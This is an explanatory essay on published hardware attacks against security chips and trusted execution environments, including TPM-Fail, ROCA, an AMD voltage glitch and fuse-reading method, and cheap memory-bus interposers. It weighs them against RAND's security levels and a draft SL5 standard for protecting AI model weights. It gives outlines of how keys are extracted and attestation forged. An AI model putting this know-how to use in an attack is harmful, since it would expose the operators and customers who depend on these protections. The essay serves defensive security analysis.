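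The budget figures are more definite. One US project for breaking commercial security products received $35 million in 2012, had more than 200 staff, and planned to have new capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013. Roche broke Infineon's library in about two years, largely alone. The budget papers concern one country and are more than a decade old, but Christopher Soghoian of the ACLU told The Intercept that Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers could quite likely find the same flaws.

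None of the five breaks required touching a chip's internal circuits, but Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a small US company that analysed chips, had done this to an Infineon chip used as a TPM. He explained how at the Black Hat conference in February 2010. He dissolved the package with acid, removed part of the protective mesh above the circuits and placed a fine needle on the lines that carried data inside the chip. He took about six months to work out the method. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible and that it required too much skill to affect many users. That is a reasonable answer for a laptop owner, but a state needs only a few skilled people and may care about only a few chips.

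### The five breaks from a server operator's side

Google's Titan Security Key does not protect a server directly, so a state would attack an administrator's key and could then log in with all of that person's rights. The attack would take an hour or less on an older YubiKey, which a state might be able to take from a hotel room or during a border inspection for that long. An intelligence service could probably make or buy a new case to replace the one it had cut open.

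Older YubiHSM 2 devices have the same flaw as the YubiKey. If an operator keeps its software-signing key in one, an attacker who extracts the key can sign malicious updates for every server that trusts it.

Of the five attacks, TPM-Fail is the most like an ordinary remote intrusion. A state that recovered a VPN server's key could impersonate the server to the operator's staff if it could also redirect their traffic. The key would not decrypt connections the state had recorded earlier, because the server uses it only to prove its identity. The attack needs about 44,000 handshakes that the client breaks off, which is conspicuous over five hours but less so over a month, at about one a minute.

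An intruder who already controls a server can instead steal its TPM's attestation key by timing the TPM's operations from that server, then use the key to hide the intrusion.

ROCA favours an attacker with a lot of computers. Factoring a 2,048-bit key takes at most 141 core-years, so an attacker with 100,000 processor cores could do it in about half a day. At 2017 cloud prices, the $35 million in the leaked budget would have paid for factoring at least 860 keys. States are also more likely than other attackers to have years of intercepted messages that they could decrypt with the factored keys.

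The state can do the difficult part of the AMD glitch in its own laboratory. SecurityWeek's *Voltage Glitching Attack on AMD Chips Poses Risk to Cloud Environments* reports that the researchers needed four hours to prepare a system, and concludes that this significantly lowers the real-world risk. But the four hours are much less of an obstacle to someone working on a CPU they have bought than to an intruder in a server room.

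The T2 was in Macs, few of which are used as servers, so an administrator's laptop is a more likely target. A state that plugs a cable into it can change what the Mac runs and probably record the passwords the administrator types, including those for servers. The changes to the T2 disappear when the chip restarts, but the state may already have the passwords by then.

| Case | Access needed | One chip or many | Repairable? | What the operator might notice | Guarantee that falls |
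|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Security Key | About 10 hours with an administrator's token | One account per recording | Only with a new token | A missing or damaged token, or signature counts that don't match | Keys stay in the chip |
| TPM-Fail | A network connection to a service that signs with the TPM, or control of the machine | One key per attack | Yes, with new firmware and new keys | Thousands of broken-off connections, or nothing if the attacker controls the machine | Keys stay in the chip; attestation |
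| ROCA | A public key | Every weak key, with a separate computation for each | Partly: new keys work, but old messages stay readable | Nothing | Keys are too hard to guess |
| AMD voltage glitch | Hours with any CPU of the right generation | One key can vouch for many false machines | No | Nothing at the data centre; perhaps an unfamiliar chip ID in a report | Only approved firmware runs; attestation |
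| Apple T2 | A cable to the Mac | One Mac at a time | No, though reinstalling the software removes changes | An unexpected restart | Only approved firmware runs |

### Guards and cameras

Guards, cameras and locked cages make physical attacks on a data centre's chips harder, but not irrelevant. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stronger attestation, argues that machines in tightly guarded buildings better resist attacks that require a device inside the server. The same is true of any physical attack on a particular machine. To read one customer's memory or replace one server's firmware by hand, a state has to get a person to that server and keep them there long enough to do it.

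Guards offer no protection against a remote attacker. Moghimi (2020), in *Remote Timing Attacks On TPMs AKA TPM Fail*, divides side-channel attackers into those with physical access, those who share the machine and those who are remote. TPM-Fail worked remotely, and ROCA does not require contact with the machine.

Guards don't protect attestation either, because a state can use the voltage glitch to extract an endorsement key from a CPU it has bought. It could then redirect the customer's traffic to deliver a false report without entering the server room.

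Since May 2026, a state has not needed the voltage glitch either, at least for one generation of CPU. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret behind AMD's endorsement keys on an EPYC 7413, a Zen 3 server CPU.

Shen and Qin's attack exploits a mistake in how the CPU's boot ROM decrypts firmware. AMD had listed the flaw in a 2021 security bulletin without explaining it, and had released firmware with a higher version number so that customers could refuse the old firmware. But the boot ROM cannot be changed and still accepts old versions. Shen and Qin worked out the flaw themselves, loaded an old version and ran their own code on the security processor.

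They then found that the hardware stops software from reading the fuses that contain the secret, but not from writing to them. A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. One of their two methods sets a bit, restarts the machine and compares the new endorsement key with the previous one. If they match, the bit was already 1. After 256 restarts they know the whole secret and can compute the endorsement key for every firmware version, as Buhren and Krachenfels did with the glitch.

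This method overwrites the CPU's secret, so the CPU computes keys that AMD has never certified. An operator might notice that one of its servers no longer passes attestation. If the state used its own CPU instead, it would lose only that CPU.

Shen and Qin rewrote the server's flash memory through its management controller, which administrators use to control a machine remotely. An attacker who does the same needs administrator rights but not physical access. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect customers from such an attacker, so it cannot dismiss the attack as physical. AMD replied that an internal expert did not believe "any action is necessary", because the second step depends on the first, which uses a known flaw. But customers cannot rely on the firmware version in the report, because the attacker can now sign a report with any version number.

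Buyers who never use attestation have a different problem. Shen and Qin warn that someone in the supply chain could plant code on the security processor while the server still starts normally. An operator can remove this code by reinstalling AMD's official firmware image on the flash chip of every server on arrival.

### Reading keys from the memory slots

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The attacks targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that shields a customer's program or virtual machine from whoever runs the server. AMD's version is SEV. Intel has SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine.

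All of them encrypt memory, so an interposer captures only encrypted data. But on servers the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can tell when a value reappears there without decrypting it. The older SGX on desktop and laptop CPUs did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the stronger method to protect up to a terabyte.

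*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeated values reveal a key. The signing code fetches a table entry for each small group of bits in the nonce, as Intel's TPM did. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry and watched which ones the code fetched. This gave them the whole nonce, and with it an Intel attestation key, from a single signature. Constant-time code does not prevent this attack, because the attacker compares values instead of measuring time.

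Earlier work had estimated that this kind of equipment cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and used tweezers and a simple soldering iron. *WireTap*, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, cost about the same, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. For *Battering RAM*, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built a module for under 50 euros.

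*Battering RAM* uses an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through the second address. Intel and AMD added firmware checks against this trick after the BadRAM attack in 2024. The new interposer defeats those checks by redirecting addresses only once the machine is running, according to TU Graz's talk announcement *Past the Perimeter* (2026).

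| Attack | Systems | Hardware cost | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The machine's attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

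The attacks are also quick once the equipment works. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* gives 45 minutes for WireTap, and a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. But Chuang and colleagues' equipment could monitor only one memory channel, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted there. An intruder in a data centre would therefore need administrator rights as well as physical access.

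A state could use any suitable Intel server to forge attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines that Intel's service rated as fully up to date, and used them to sign false reports. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running work on a graphics processor with no protection, by presenting a report from a different computer. On AMD, they extracted keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's endorsement key.

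Neither AMD nor Intel plans to stop this attack on existing CPUs. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says no mitigation is coming because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such attacks remain out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update can change how the memory encryption works. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, but an interposer that only reads the memory bus would leave little evidence.

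The companies' position makes sense if the cloud operator guards its servers and the customer trusts it to do so, but many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies. Customers can require proof that a CPU is in a known data centre, or they can accept only CPUs listed in advance. *TEE Anchor* would add an endorsement from the organisation that runs the machine. All three measures defend against a CPU in a state's own laboratory, but they put some of the trust back in the operator.

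### RAND's levels

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al.) sorts attackers into five numbered categories by the resources they would put into one operation. It also defines five security levels, each of which is meant to withstand attackers in the category with the same number.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
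| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

An amateur could afford the equipment for the glitch on AMD's CPUs and for any of the three memory attacks. The laser attack on the RP2350 would cost a level 3 attacker only a quarter of its budget. Most of the research teams were far smaller than the group at level 4. A state at level 5 can repeat every published attack, and it would spend most of its extra resources on unpublished flaws and on getting people close to the hardware.

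### What the SL5 standard requires

The most detailed plan for level 5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to a non-profit task force that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, and want AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips.

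Some of the draft's measures would work even if every security chip failed. The protected network has no connection to the outside, so a remote client could not time a TPM's signatures as in TPM-Fail. A hardware limit also restricts how fast data can leave the machines that hold an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The draft does not specify the limit, but at 100 kilobytes a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take almost four months.

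The racks for these machines must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. This should defeat an antenna in the next room. It would not stop an insider who opens the rack and holds a probe over a chip, the method Roche and his colleagues used.

The draft therefore also requires tamper protection inside AI accelerators, the chips that train and run the models. This protection has to cover every place where data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and memory as well as the root of trust. The chip should detect tampering and may respond by erasing its secrets. Manufacturers also have to guard against tampering during design and production, since someone who alters a chip in the factory can bypass all the other protections.

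Accelerators on sale in 2026 fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers exclude physical attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and check code. If someone can forge the CPU's attestation, the accelerator's protection is also in doubt. New hardware features take years, and the draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be ready in time. Nevo adds that the US government has kept some anti-tamper technology from industry and should consider releasing it.

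### Custody and inspection

Under the draft, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the protected area, and everyone else needs an escort. Two people must approve critical operations on the model or its keys, which the operator can enforce by splitting a cryptographic secret between them. These rules make a single bribed technician much less useful to a state, but they also give it a reason to recruit two people, or someone at a supplier. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough, and they raise the possibility of government help.

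The draft requires operators to test a sample of new accelerators, for instance by confirming that they reject unsigned code. Operators must also inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. A careful inspection should find an interposer in a memory slot or an extra microcontroller on a motherboard, but it will not show that someone removed the CPU, copied a key from it and put it back.

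RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more restrictive design for facilities that only run trained models. It separates the system into strictly isolated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The most critical components would be small, purpose-built and checked by mathematical proof. RAND says such a centre can be built now with proven technology. Because it would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. Nevo's essay says that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. The two statements are compatible because RAND's design gives up much of the flexibility that AI companies want.

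### Stolen keys and shared chips

The SL5 draft calls the key in an accelerator's fuses its "unforgeable identity". Researchers have extracted the keys that served this purpose in AMD and Intel server CPUs and used them to forge reports. Yet the draft does not require operators to revoke an extracted key, or even to decide when to treat a key as stolen.

An operator can partly close this gap by keeping an inventory of its chips. It would record each chip's identity on arrival, reject reports from any chip not on the list, and remove a chip from the list when it fails, leaves the building or turns out to have a flaw. An attacker who copied a key from one of the operator's CPUs before delivery could still produce reports that the operator would accept, unless the chip lets its owner add a new secret on arrival, as Caliptra does.

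For connections between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that one supplier's mistake does not expose the traffic. ROCA shows how this could fail, because two competing devices could easily contain the same flawed chip or cryptographic library. The draft counts suppliers as different if different companies make the devices, so an operator would also have to find out whose chips are inside. The rule applies only to these devices, and the draft does not require a second root of trust to confirm what an accelerator reports about itself.
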